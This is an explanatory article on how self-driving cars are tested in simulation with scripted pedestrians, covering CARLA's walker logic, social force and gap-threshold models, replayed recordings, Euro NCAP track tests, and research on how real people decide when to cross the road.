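# Scripted pedestrians in simulation tests of self-driving cars, and how real crossing behaviour differs

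## How is a self-driving car tested in simulation?

Developers test self-driving cars on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. In simulation, the software that would drive a real car drives a virtual one, on a virtual road among virtual cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Most of these pedestrians are scripted, which means that a tester has fixed their path, speed and starting time in advance, or that a short rule sets them walking when the car comes near. People on real streets hesitate, hurry and turn back, so a car that copes with scripted pedestrians may still fail with real ones.

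In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a zebra crossing at 30 km/h, with no traffic lights and no other traffic. They ran the test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use. They placed a pedestrian 2 metres back from the kerb and 4 metres from the middle of the car's lane when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds from the crossing. They ran each version 20 times for every pairing of pedestrian and driving software.

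The driving software is the system under test, and testers call the car it controls the ego vehicle. Wang, Dogar and colleagues tested two systems. One was Autoware, a full open-source driving program that detects pedestrians from sensor data and plans around them. The other was a much simpler controller that comes with CARLA and brakes at preset thresholds.

A test's scenario specifies the road, the starting positions, the other road users and what they do. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels of detail, called functional, abstract, logical and concrete. "A car meets a waiting pedestrian at a zebra crossing" is a functional scenario. Specifying a start between 6 and 18 seconds gives a logical scenario, which covers a family of tests, and specifying a start at exactly 6 seconds gives a concrete one, which a simulator can run.

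Here the only other road user is the pedestrian. Her controller might be a fixed path, a model of how people decide, or CARLA's built-in AI walker, which steers a figure to a destination along a navigation map. Many times a second, the simulator works out what the car's sensors would pick up, passes this to the driving software, moves the car according to the steering and braking commands that come back, and moves the pedestrian.

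The oracle, the rule that decides whether the car passed, comes last. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe it as a check on the finished run that gives each property a pass or fail. Some oracles check only for collisions. Others also fail a car for breaking traffic rules, leaving its lane or coming too close. For example, a car that brakes hard and stops a metre from the pedestrian passes the collision check but might fail a stricter one.

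### Why developers simulate

Dangerous encounters with pedestrians are rare per mile driven. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says it now drives more than 4 million miles a week. Over 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026, it counts 6 pedestrian crashes with a reported injury, where it would expect 81 from human drivers on the same streets. That is one per 37 million miles for the taxis and one per 2.7 million for human drivers. At those rates, the whole fleet would go about nine weeks between such crashes, so waiting for them is an impractical way to find out whether last week's change to the braking software helped. Near misses are more common, but they are unpredictable and no two are the same.

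Comparing death rates takes even more driving. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. They add that a software change can call for new evidence.

Testers cannot stage dangerous cases with real people. For example, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* that a two-year-old fell in a San Francisco crosswalk in late August 2026 as a Waymo taxi approached. Her father said the car nearly ran her over and stopped within 13 feet of her, while the company said it would not have hit her. On a closed track, a dummy can stand in for the person, but it makes no decisions. In a simulator, a tester can rerun the scene a thousand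 times, making the child fall half a second later or a metre further on.

Repetition also lets testers compare two versions of the software by putting both through the same encounter. Repeated runs can end differently, however, so a single pass or failure is weak evidence even in a simulator. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a testbed that rebuilds recorded streets as interactive scenes. When they reran identical set-ups with two driving programs, 5 to 6% of the runs changed between collision and no collision.

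### Looks, movement and decisions

Fidelity is how accurately a model represents chosen properties of the real thing, and a simulator can have it in one respect but not another. Sensor fidelity is how closely the simulated camera images and laser returns, from painted stripes or a pedestrian's coat for example, match real ones. Physical fidelity is how accurately the simulator reproduces motion, such as how far the car travels before it stops and how quickly a standing person reaches walking speed. Behavioural realism is how closely the simulated pedestrian's decisions about when to step out and when to wait match a real person's.

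The dispute over scripted pedestrians is about how they decide when to cross. A photorealistic figure with a natural gait may still walk out in front of a car that any adult would have let pass, and a grey cylinder could in principle time its crossing as people do. How much appearance matters depends on the purpose of the test. Practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study across several companies, similarly held that a simulator adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

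Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real tests. Only 12 aimed at realistic pedestrians or other vulnerable road users, while 84 dealt solely with perception and 15 solely with the behaviour of other traffic. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise simulation tools for focusing mainly on graphical realism and filling the road with vehicles that follow simple rules or replay recorded paths.

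*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares simulation, two mixed set-ups and real driving, and divides the gap between simulation and reality into perception, actuation and behaviour. "Behaviour" here means the tested car's behaviour, not the pedestrian's. The study found that errors in perception distort results more than errors in actuation, but this does not show how much the pedestrian's decisions matter.

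### Open loop and closed loop

In open-loop testing, the software receives a recording of a real drive and proposes a path at each moment, and the tester compares each path with the one the human driver took. *CriticalScenes* (2026) points out that this omits the effect of the software's choices on what happens next. Suppose the recorded driver slowed for the zebra crossing, but the software proposes to keep its speed. The next frame still shows the car slowing. The software gets a poor score for that moment, then continues from the safe position the human driver reached by slowing.

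In closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what follows, and other road users can react to it. If the software fails to brake, the simulated car reaches the crossing at 30 km/h. Closed-loop and open-loop tests can rank the same software differently, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons. Open-loop tests score the software in situations a human expert got into, rather than the ones it would get itself into, which closed-loop tests cover. Open-loop scoring also penalises sound choices that differ from the recorded one, such as stopping a little earlier. However, closed-loop results depend on the details of the simulator.

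Some tests fall in between, such as *DriveE2E* (2025), which lets the tested car move freely and computes new sensor images for it, but has all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Li, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of replaying vehicles in this way by running 656 episodes twice, once with replayed vehicles and once with vehicles that brake for an obstacle. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault ended 195 episodes with replay and 9 with reacting vehicles. Nearly all of those under replay were rear-end collisions, in which a recorded vehicle hit the tested car because it was no longer where the original car had been. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 with replay to 139 with reacting vehicles, a difference that could be due to chance.

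A pedestrian replayed from a recording also does not react to the car being tested. If she started crossing because the recorded driver slowed down for her, she will start crossing in the simulation even if the test car has not slowed down.

### Three measures of an encounter

Time to arrival (TTA) is the number of seconds until the approaching car reaches the crossing point if it keeps its speed:

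$$\text{TTA} = \frac{\text{distance to the crossing point}}{\text{current speed}}$$

At 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, a car 50 metres away has a TTA of 6 seconds. At 60 km/h, its TTA from the same distance is 3 seconds. TTA does not indicate whether the car will keep its speed, which is often what the pedestrian most wants to know.

Gap acceptance is a pedestrian's decision to cross before an approaching car arrives. Testers usually report it as a rate, so a pedestrian who crosses first in 8 of 20 runs has a rate of 40%. Wang, Dogar and colleagues count a gap as accepted whenever the pedestrian crosses before the car reaches the point where their paths meet, so their rate includes runs in which the pedestrian waits for the car to stop and then walks. Their pedestrian also starts 2 metres behind the kerb. At a walking pace of 4.8 km/h, she takes 1.5 seconds to reach the kerb, and a time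 to arrival (TTA) of 6 seconds has then shrunk to 4.5. The researchers therefore warn against comparing their TTAs with those from experiments in which people decide at the kerb.

Post-encroachment time (PET) looks back at how close the two came. Criticality Metrics' *Post Encroachment Time (PET)*, an entry in an online catalogue of safety measures, defines it as

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{entry}}(\text{second road user}) - t_{\text{exit}}(\text{first road user})$$

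where both times refer to the area in which their paths cross. Suppose the car holds 30 km/h from a TTA of 6 seconds and the pedestrian sets off at once at 4.8 km/h. She covers the 4 metres to the middle of the lane in 3 seconds, and the car arrives 3 seconds after her, a PET of 3. If she hesitates for 2 seconds first, the PET is 1. Wang, Dogar and colleagues treat anything under 1.5 seconds as unsafe, and the catalogue gives more than 2 seconds as a normal interaction.

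This example treats the crossing area as a single point, as Wang, Dogar and colleagues do. If the area were instead a strip as wide as a 1.8-metre car, the hesitant pedestrian would need another 0.7 seconds to clear it, and her PET would fall to about 0.3 seconds. PET figures from two studies are comparable only if both define the crossing area the same way.

PET has no value if both parties are in the area at once, so testers must count collisions separately. A car that brakes violently, stops just short and then pulls away can also record a PET long enough to seem safe, because it enters the area late. Wang, Dogar and colleagues therefore also record any braking harder than 2.5 metres per second squared. At that rate a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 30 km/h, so a car that starts braking closer to the crossing than that and still stops in time has exceeded the limit.

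### Why pedestrians are harder to model than cars

A simulated car has few options, since it stays in a lane, keeps some distance from the vehicle ahead and mostly obeys the signals. A simple car-following rule captures a fair part of this behaviour, though it misses much of the variation between drivers. A pedestrian can stop, turn back, break into a run or cross where there is no crossing. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) let their simulated pedestrian stop, walk, run or step back, and it chooses again every 0.3 seconds. Because a crossing lasts several seconds, even these four actions allow a great many different crossings.

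A real pedestrian also reacts to the car being tested. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) includes this in its equations, with one term for the time gap the pedestrian faces and another for how that gap is changing. She therefore remains fairly likely to cross in front of a nearby car if it is clearly giving way. The car slows because she seems about to cross, which in turn leads her to cross. A tester who scripts her movements in advance has to guess what the car will do, which is what the test is meant to find out.

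Real-world data help less than one might hope. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) used recordings of people in front of real automated vehicles to predict only whether a pedestrian would speed up or slow down at each moment. The model's accuracy was moderate, and it left much of the variation unexplained. It also left out other traffic and people walking in groups, so pedestrians may be more predictable than this result suggests. After a 2025 workshop on modelling road users, Cornelisse wrote in *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving* (2025) that researchers had become quite good at modelling ordinary driving but still struggled with rare, high-stakes conflicts, probably because the data are sparse and sensitive and people respond to danger so differently. She was writing mainly about drivers, but the difficulty is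 unlikely to be smaller with pedestrians.

### False alarms and missing hazards

A poor pedestrian model can mislead a developer in two ways. It can produce false alarms, which are failures that would not occur on a real street, or it can leave out hazards, so that the car passes because it never encounters them. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the result of the second error false confidence.

False alarms waste engineering time and can lead developers to correct faults the car does not have. But a test can be unfair to the car even when its pedestrian is realistic. A car at 30 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, roughly the limit on dry asphalt, needs 4.3 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly, so braking cannot keep it from hitting a pedestrian who steps out 4 metres ahead. Li, Sifakis and colleagues object to tests that fail a car for situations beyond its physical abilities,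 and call such a verdict a false rejection. Children do run out from between parked cars, so the fault in a test like that lies with the oracle, which fails the car for a crash it could not have avoided. The pedestrian model is at fault when, run after run, an adult with a clear view of the car walks out in front of it and stands still.

Hazards missing from a simulation are harder to notice than false alarms. For example, driving software that drives close behind anyone who has just cleared its lane would pass every test with scripted pedestrians who always walk straight to the far kerb. It would first fail with a person who saw a van in the next lane and stepped back. An engineer can replay a false alarm and see that the pedestrian behaved absurdly, but when the model cannot produce a hazard, there is no run to replay and the test report shows only passes.

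## What does a scripted pedestrian do?

The simplest scripted pedestrian stands at the roadside until the car comes within a set distance, then walks straight across at a constant speed. Testers call the condition that starts the walk a trigger. The pedestrian senses nothing, because the simulator measures the distance to the car. Once the walk starts, the simulator keeps moving the pedestrian forward at every time step, whatever the car does.

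Testers can write such pedestrians in a scenario language, a programming language for describing tests. *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (Miceli-Barone, Lascarides and Innes, 2023) explains how one of these, Scenic, works. A Scenic program gives ranges for starting distances and speeds, and a behaviour for each road user. Scenic then picks values at random from the ranges and passes the resulting scene to a simulator such as CARLA. A pedestrian might walk at 1.2 metres per second in one run and 1.6 in the next, but her speed doesn't change within a run unless the tester has also written rules for reacting to the car.

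### A worked example

Suppose a car approaches at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second. The pedestrian stands 4 metres from the middle of its lane and will walk at 1.4 metres per second, so she needs 2.9 seconds to get there. To make the two meet, the tester sets the trigger at the distance the car covers in that time:

$$d_{\text{trigger}} = 8.33 \times \frac{4}{1.4} \approx 24 \text{ metres}$$

If neither reacts, the car hits her in the middle of the lane. The table shows what happens when the car brakes, with times counted from when she sets off. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the pedestrian is treated as a point, so she is in its path from 2.2 to 3.5 seconds.

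| What the car does | What happens to the car | Where the pedestrian is then |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | Reaches her line after 2.9 s at 30 km/h | In the middle of the lane; the car hits her |
| Brakes gently (2.5 m/s²) after 1 s | Stops 1.6 m short after 4.3 s | 2.1 m past the middle, clear of the car |
| Brakes hard (8 m/s²) after 2 s | Stops 2.8 m short after 3.0 s | 0.3 m past the middle, still in front of the car |
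| Brakes moderately (4 m/s²) after 2 s | Reaches her line after 3.2 s at 13 km/h | 0.5 m past the middle; the car hits her |

In every row, her position is 1.4 metres per second times the elapsed time. In the last row, she is 40 centimetres short of safety when the car reaches her. A real person might have jumped clear, or frozen in the middle of the lane a second earlier, but a scripted pedestrian can do neither.

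Braking can even cause a collision. Suppose a tester tries several triggers, including one at 12 metres. A car 4.5 metres long that keeps its speed is past the pedestrian's line after 2.0 seconds, when she is still 0.3 metres outside its path. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared after half a second, it is still across her line when she reaches its path, and she walks into its side. Almost any real pedestrian would have stopped, but an oracle that checks only for contact still records a collision.

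The effect of a distance trigger also depends on the car's speed. If the driving software detects a pedestrian at the kerb and has already slowed the car to 20 km/h, the car takes 4.3 seconds to cover the 24 metres. By then she is 2 metres past the middle, and the conflict the tester planned doesn't happen. Triggering on time to arrival (TTA) corrects for this. At 20 km/h, a TTA of 2.9 seconds means she starts when the car is 16 metres away. However, the trigger doesn't account for changes in the car's speed after she starts.

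### The same walk on a test track

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, tests automatic braking in almost the same encounter, using real cars and jointed dummies. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) specifies an adult dummy that walks from the near side at 5 km/h (1.39 metres per second), another that runs from the far side at 8 km/h, and a child dummy that comes out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h. The car approaches at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 10. A companion bulletin, *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), places the walking adult 4 metres from the middle of the car's path at the start and allows the dummy 1 metre to get up to speed.

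The protocol defines each encounter by the collision that would follow if the car did not brake, including the point of impact on the front of the car, given as a percentage of the car's width. On a car 1.8 metres wide, changing that point from 25% to 75% moves it 0.9 metres, so a dummy walking at 5 km/h has to start 0.65 seconds earlier. The timing does not depend on what the car does once it detects the dummy.

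The bulletin adds variations, which Euro NCAP calls robustness layers. In one, the near-side adult crosses at 8 km/h, and in another the dummy starts 3 metres from the middle of the car's path instead of 4. Others add a lamp post, a bin, parked bicycles, a dark SUV or a second dummy standing by the road. The variations test whether the braking system still works in a cluttered scene or with less warning. In all of them, the dummy walks or runs straight across without hesitating or turning back.

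### CARLA's AI walker

CARLA's built-in pedestrian needs only a destination and a maximum speed. CARLA (2026) gives it five commands: start, stop, pick a random location, go to a location and set the maximum speed. The simulator does the rest automatically, and its code is public, so anyone can read exactly what it does.

CARLA first plans the pedestrian's route, using a navigation map that divides the ground into pavement, crossings, grass and road. It looks for the route with the lowest total weight, and CARLA's *Navigation.cpp* (2026) weights a metre of road ten times as heavily as a metre of grass. The same file sets a default top speed of 1.47 metres per second and allows an acceleration of 160 metres per second squared, about sixteen times that of gravity, so the pedestrian reaches full speed almost instantly. CARLA's *Navigation.h* (2026) initially sets the share of pedestrians who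 may walk on the open road at zero, so by default they may cross only at marked crossings. A tester can raise that share to include some or all of them.

At the kerb, the walker goes through a short routine, which CARLA's *WalkerManager.cpp* (2026) and CARLA's *WalkerEvent.cpp* (2026) set out between them:

1. She stops where her route leaves the pavement.
2. The program finds the nearest traffic light and keeps her waiting while it shows green or yellow to cars.
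3. It then checks whether any vehicle is within 6 metres of her, looking towards the far side of the crossing. If there is none, she walks.
4. If she has not set off after 60 seconds, she gives up and gets a new random route.

The search for a traffic light has no distance limit, so a scripted pedestrian at a crossing without signals may wait for a light several streets away.

Wang, Dogar and colleagues write that the AI walker has no decision making, no prediction of how vehicles will move and no model of crossing behaviour. Step 3 is a decision of a kind, but a very crude one. The walker's program receives each vehicle's position and outline but not its speed, so it applies the same 6-metre limit to fast and slow cars. A car at 30 km/h covers that distance in 0.7 seconds. If the car is 7 metres away, the walker sets off, and from a kerb 2 metres from the middle of the lane she reaches the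 car's path at about the same moment as the car does. A car moving at 10 km/h from 5 metres away would take 1.8 seconds to arrive, yet it holds her back. A car that has stopped close to the crossing to let her go first can also hold her back, until it drives off or her 60 seconds run out.

Once she is on the road, the program makes no more checks of this sort. It treats each vehicle as a box with a 0.8-metre margin around it, and steers her around the box if it gets in her way. She cannot decide halfway across that the car is coming too fast and go back. She may still turn round if she has barely moved for 4 seconds, because the program then gives her a new random destination, which may be behind her.

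CARLA also has a newer version of the walker, which runs on the simulator's server. According to CARLA's *WalkerController.h* (2026), it walks at 1.39 metres per second by default, and one random draw per walker determines whether it may enter crossings and roads at all. The same file lets testers bypass navigation and control a pedestrian directly at up to 147 km/h. This is far faster than anyone can run, so testers have to choose a plausible speed themselves.

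### The social force model

Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár proposed the social force model in 1995 to describe how people move in crowds. It treats a pedestrian as a particle that her destination pulls forward and that other people and walls push away. In a simple form, her acceleration is

$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = \frac{v_0\,\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{v}}{\tau} + \sum_j \mathbf{f}_j + \sum_w \mathbf{f}_w + \text{noise}$$

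Here $\mathbf{v}$ is her current velocity, $v_0$ is her preferred walking speed, $\mathbf{e}$ is the direction of her destination and $\tau$ is the time she takes to adjust. Each $\mathbf{f}_j$ is a push away from another person, and each $\mathbf{f}_w$ is a push away from a wall or other boundary. The noise term represents random variation.

With a preferred speed of 1.4 metres per second and a $\tau$ of half a second, the first term makes a standing pedestrian start accelerating at 2.8 metres per second squared and reach 63% of her preferred speed after half a second. This is a more natural start than the AI walker's. The model also reproduces patterns nobody programmed into it, such as the lanes that form when two streams of people pass through each other.

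The pushes weaken quickly with distance:

$$|\mathbf{f}_j| = A\,e^{-d/B}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $A$ the strength of the push at contact and $B$ its reach. For people in a crowd, $B$ is around 0.3 metres. To use the model on a street, one has to add cars as a further source of pushes, and that reach is then far too short. At 3 metres, the push is about 1/22,000 of its strength at contact, so she would walk to the edge of the car's path almost undisturbed. If the tester raises $B$ to 3 metres, she starts to respond earlier, but a parked car 3 metres away now pushes her with 37% of its full strength. Making the push depend on the car's speed as well helps with parked cars, at the price of another number to set.

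Even a well-tuned version contains no decision to wait or to go. The pedestrian slows down, drifts sideways or hovers where the pull of the far kerb balances the push of the car. She is not judging whether the car will stop, although her hovering may look like hesitation. Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025), in *HABIT*, a benchmark that adds recorded human movements to CARLA, describe models of this kind as easy to interpret but find that they need careful tuning and struggle with the subtler ways in which pedestrians interact.

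### Crossing by rule

A fixed gap threshold adds the missing decision about whether to cross. The pedestrian crosses if the car's TTA is longer than a set number of seconds and waits if it is shorter. With a threshold of 4 seconds, she lets a car at 30 km/h go first if it is closer than 33 metres, and a car at 60 km/h if it is closer than 67 metres. This rule is more sensible than CARLA's 6 metres because it takes speed into account. But the cutoff is much too sharp, because she never accepts a gap of 3.9 seconds and always accepts one of 4.1, whereas real people differ from one another and from one attempt to the next.

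Such a pedestrian can respond to a car that gives way if the simulator keeps checking the TTA. A car 20 metres away at 30 km/h has a TTA of 2.4 seconds, so she waits. If it slows to 14 km/h at about the same distance, its TTA rises to 5 seconds and she sets off. She would also set off if the driver were slowing for another reason, such as to look for a house number. If the car then speeds up, she keeps walking, because the rule applies only at the kerb.

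Other rules leave out the gap altogether. Jan, Kleen and Berns (2020), in *Self-aware Pedestrians Modeling for Testing Autonomous Vehicles in Simulation*, built pedestrians for testing driverless shuttles in pedestrian zones. Each one looks for obstacles in a fan of directions, chooses a direction and then sets its speed as

$$v = \min\left(v_{\text{pref}},\ \frac{f}{t_{\text{coll}}}\right)$$

where $v_{\text{pref}}$ is its preferred speed, $f$ the distance to the first obstacle and $t_{\text{coll}}$ a minimum time to collision that is the same for everyone. If $t_{\text{coll}}$ is 2 seconds, for example, a pedestrian 2 metres from a wall slows to 1 metre per second and goes on slowing as the wall gets nearer. If the chosen direction crosses the path of a moving vehicle nearby, the speed drops to zero until the vehicle has passed or stopped. The tester can switch this off for some pedestrians,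 who then walk in front of vehicles. Jan and colleagues call that option "childlike".

A pedestrian who always yields makes the test very easy. She stays out of the way as long as the car keeps moving, so even a car that could not detect people might pass. A pedestrian who never yields tests the brakes, but not how the car copes with someone who edges forward and waits to see whether it slows down. Much of the difficulty of driving in a town comes from such encounters. Mixing the two types covers more cases, but each pedestrian's decision is still fixed before she sees what the car will do.

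The other common simplification is to give every pedestrian the same speed. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second spends 1.3 seconds in the path of a 1.8-metre-wide car, while one walking at 1 metre per second spends 1.8 seconds there. A car that starts moving again too early could therefore pass every test with the faster walker and hit the slower one. Driving software developed with uniform pedestrians can also come to rely on their uniformity. Ramesh and colleagues warn of models that rely on people crossing in a straight line or yielding predictably, and do badly when someone behaves ambiguously.

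### Replayed recordings

Replaying a real person's recorded movements avoids most of these simplifications. Vasquez and Farooq (2019), in *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System Using Naturalistic Dataset*, used recordings of 160 people who crossed a virtual street while wearing headsets. The system logged where each person stood and which way they faced about ten times a second, over 2,463 crossings. Waiting times and walking speeds varied widely. They argued that such data capture details missing from simulators of the time, such as where people look before crossing and false starts, in which someone sets off and then turns back.

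They then used the recordings to train a simulated car to brake by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score to maximise. In each run, the car started 160 metres away at 40 km/h while a randomly chosen recording played at the crossing. But the people in the recordings had been watching different cars, and had been told to wait for a good moment and not to interrupt the traffic. Suppose a recording starts with the run and shows someone who waited 13 seconds before crossing. Her careful crossing becomes reckless in the simulation, because a car that has kept its speed is only 16 metres away when she steps out and arrives 1.4 seconds later.

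Two details of the training show the difficulty. The researchers penalised speed, partly so the car wouldn't learn to risk driving past before the pedestrian started crossing. They also ended each run as soon as the car stopped completely, so the recorded pedestrian never had to respond to a stopped car.

HABIT combines recorded movement with a trigger. Ramesh and colleagues started with about 30,000 clips of human movement, mostly from motion-capture studies of everyday activities unrelated to traffic. They searched the descriptions for words related to walking, checked the remaining clips by eye and kept 4,730. In the simulator, a pedestrian shifts her weight or looks around until the approaching car triggers a clip in which she crosses, tries to cross or stays where she is. The program reroutes her if she is about to walk into a wall or a parked car, but lets her collide with a moving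 car. She looks much more like a real person than a figure that glides across at constant speed. Some clips include hesitation, but it comes at the same point in the clip whether the car is braking or speeding up.

### Why testers keep using scripts

Scripts need little computing time. A computer can add to a position or compare a distance with a threshold almost instantly, and CARLA's navigation system can handle up to 500 walkers and vehicles together. Scripts are also short and easy to check. The Scenic programs that Miceli-Barone and colleagues collected averaged 512 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or roughly a page of code. In 2023 the researchers had GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, write such programs from one or two sentences of English. With corrections from a user, it succeeded in 8 cases out of 16, and the failures often involved the direction in which cars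 and pedestrians moved relative to each other. An engineer can find and correct such a mistake by reading the program, but it is much harder to tell why a model with many interacting parts made someone step out too early.

Above all, a script can be repeated exactly, and Euro NCAP's procedure depends on this. The manufacturer first predicts how the car will perform at every combination of speed and impact point, and may use simulation to do so. For each kind of pedestrian crossing, Euro NCAP then picks three combinations at random from the standard range and two from a harder, extended range, and a laboratory tests them on the track. The impact speed in each test must be within 2 km/h of the prediction. A dummy that paused for half a second would be 0.7 metres behind its planned position. If the impact was planned at 25% of the car's width, the dummy would not have reached the car's path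 when the car arrived.

Exact repetition also helps developers compare two versions of driving software, because the pedestrian makes the same movements for both once she sets off. If she reacts to the car, a version that brakes a little earlier may lead her to cross sooner, and the two versions no longer face the same test. Developers who want reactive pedestrians have to run each version many times and compare the averages.

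## How do people really cross the road?

Before crossing in front of a car, a person has to decide whether there is time. While crossing, they may hurry, stop or turn back. Researchers know far more about the decision at the kerb than about what follows, because they can study it safely by showing participants oncoming cars on a screen or in virtual reality. People may take risks in these experiments that they would avoid on a street, so the direction of an effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

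### Longer gaps and the logistic curve

In *Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model* (2022), Tian, Markkula and colleagues asked 60 people aged 19 to 34 to cross a virtual one-lane road between two cars. The scene was projected onto glass panels around a 9 by 4 metre walking space, so participants could walk across. The second car followed 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds behind the first, and both kept a constant speed of 25, 30 or 35 mph (40, 48 or 56 km/h). At 30 mph, people crossed in 6% of trials with a 2-second gap, 26% with 3 seconds, 48% with 4 and 75% with 5.

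Researchers usually describe this gradual rise with a logistic curve. Petzoldt (2014), in *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates*, gives the probability of accepting a gap of $x$ seconds as

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-\alpha)/\beta}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the gap that a person accepts half the time, and $\beta$ determines how gradually the probability of acceptance changes around that gap. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the curve approaches a fixed threshold.

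For the 48 km/h trials, $\alpha$ is about 4 seconds. When Tian, Markkula and colleagues pooled all their participants, each extra second of gap multiplied the odds of crossing by about 3.5, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.79 seconds. At a gap of 3 seconds, the formula then gives

$$F(3) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1/0.79}} \approx 0.22$$

The table compares this curve with the measured rates, a typical individual's curve, and the curve of a pedestrian who crosses only if the gap is longer than 4 seconds.

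| Gap | Measured | Pooled curve (β = 0.79 s) | Typical individual (β = 0.31 s) | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 6% | 7% | under 1% | 0% |
| 3 s | 26% | 22% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 s | 48% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 s | 75% | 78% | 96% | 100% |

When the car is 3 seconds and 40 metres away, the threshold pedestrian never starts to cross, but real people did in about a quarter of trials. Tests that use the threshold pedestrian would miss this hazard.

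The pooled curve is gradual partly because some people are bolder than others, and partly because the same person doesn't always make the same choice. Tian, Markkula and colleagues separated the two effects by fitting a model that gives each participant their own baseline. In that model, an extra second multiplied a typical person's odds of crossing by about 26, which gives the $\beta$ of 0.31. So most of the spread came from differences between people. Petzoldt also found that individuals varied widely. Among 48 students watching a car approach at 30 km/h, the gap each accepted half the time averaged 3.57 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.9 seconds.

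If every simulated pedestrian follows the pooled curve, about the right share will cross at any one gap, but their behaviour over a series of gaps will be wrong. Suppose every gap between cars is 3 seconds long. A pedestrian who follows the pooled curve has a 71% chance of crossing within the first five gaps, while one who follows the typical individual's curve has an 18% chance. On a real street, the bold people would mostly cross in the first gap or two and the others would stay at the kerb.

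The value of $\alpha$ also depends on how people see the traffic. Petzoldt's students watched computer-generated clips and pressed a key to say whether they would cross. For a second experiment, he filmed a real car on an airfield taxiway. Preliminary tests showed that people would reject most of the gaps he had used before, so he changed the range from 1–5 seconds to 3–10 seconds. A threshold copied from one experiment may therefore be wrong by seconds in another setting.

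### Faster cars and shorter gaps

A car's speed affects whether people cross, even when its time to arrival (TTA) stays the same. In Tian, Markkula and colleagues' experiment, people accepted a 4-second gap in 45% of trials when the cars drove at 40 km/h and in 59% at 56 km/h. The students in Petzoldt's study accepted gaps averaging 3.57 seconds at 30 km/h and 2.98 seconds at 50 km/h.

A faster car with the same TTA is further away, but distance alone does not seem to explain when people cross. The distance Petzoldt's students accepted grew from 30 metres at the lower speed to 41 metres at the higher one. In a study by Tian, Markkula and colleagues, people crossed in 45% of trials when the second car was about 45 metres and 4 seconds away, but in only 28% when it was about 47 metres and 3 seconds away.

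Petzoldt suspected that people try to use time and misjudge it. He showed the same students the same clips again and asked them to press a key when they thought the car would have arrived. For the same true time to arrival, they estimated a later arrival for the faster car. By their own estimates, the gaps they accepted were almost identical at the two speeds, 3.80 and 3.70 seconds. Other accounts start from how quickly the car's image grows on the retina, or from sensible decisions made with imprecise vision, as in Wang's *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

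Studies disagree about which pedestrians are affected by a car's speed. In *Age-related differences in street-crossing decisions*, Lobjois and Cavallo (2007) had people judge gaps in traffic without walking. Under time pressure, every age group accepted shorter time gaps in front of faster cars. Without time pressure, only older people did so, while young people accepted about the same time gap at every speed.

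In *Elderly Pedestrians’ Visual Timing Strategies in a Simulated Street-Crossing Situation*, Cavallo, Lobjois and colleagues had 78 people walk across a 4.2-metre simulated road between two cars. The average gap they accepted fell from 3.74 seconds at 40 km/h to 3.18 seconds at 60 km/h, but the drop was statistically significant only for people over 60. The participants of Tian, Markkula and colleagues, however, responded to speed although they were all under 35. Oxley, Ihsen and colleagues (2005), in *Crossing roads safely*, concluded that people of all ages decided mainly by distance. Time pressure may explain part of the disagreement, since someone with only a moment to look may find it easier to judge a car's distance than its speed.

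The effect matters for testing because people may step out with less time to spare in front of a faster car, which also needs more room to stop. A simulated pedestrian with a fixed TTA threshold doesn't reproduce this effect, while CARLA's AI walker exaggerates it because of its 6-metre limit.

### Does waiting make people impatient?

Wang, Ebel and colleagues treat it as established that pedestrians accept shorter gaps in traffic after a long wait, citing Theofilatos and colleagues' 2021 review and meta-analysis of gap acceptance away from junctions. The evidence is hard to interpret because the people who have waited longest are not a random sample.

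Suppose half the people at a kerb always accept a 4-second gap and the other half never do. Half will cross at the first such gap and nobody will cross at the second, because only the cautious half is left. The acceptance rate would fall with waiting time, although nobody had changed their mind. If people also grew impatient, the two effects could cancel out, and a street survey might find that waiting had no effect.

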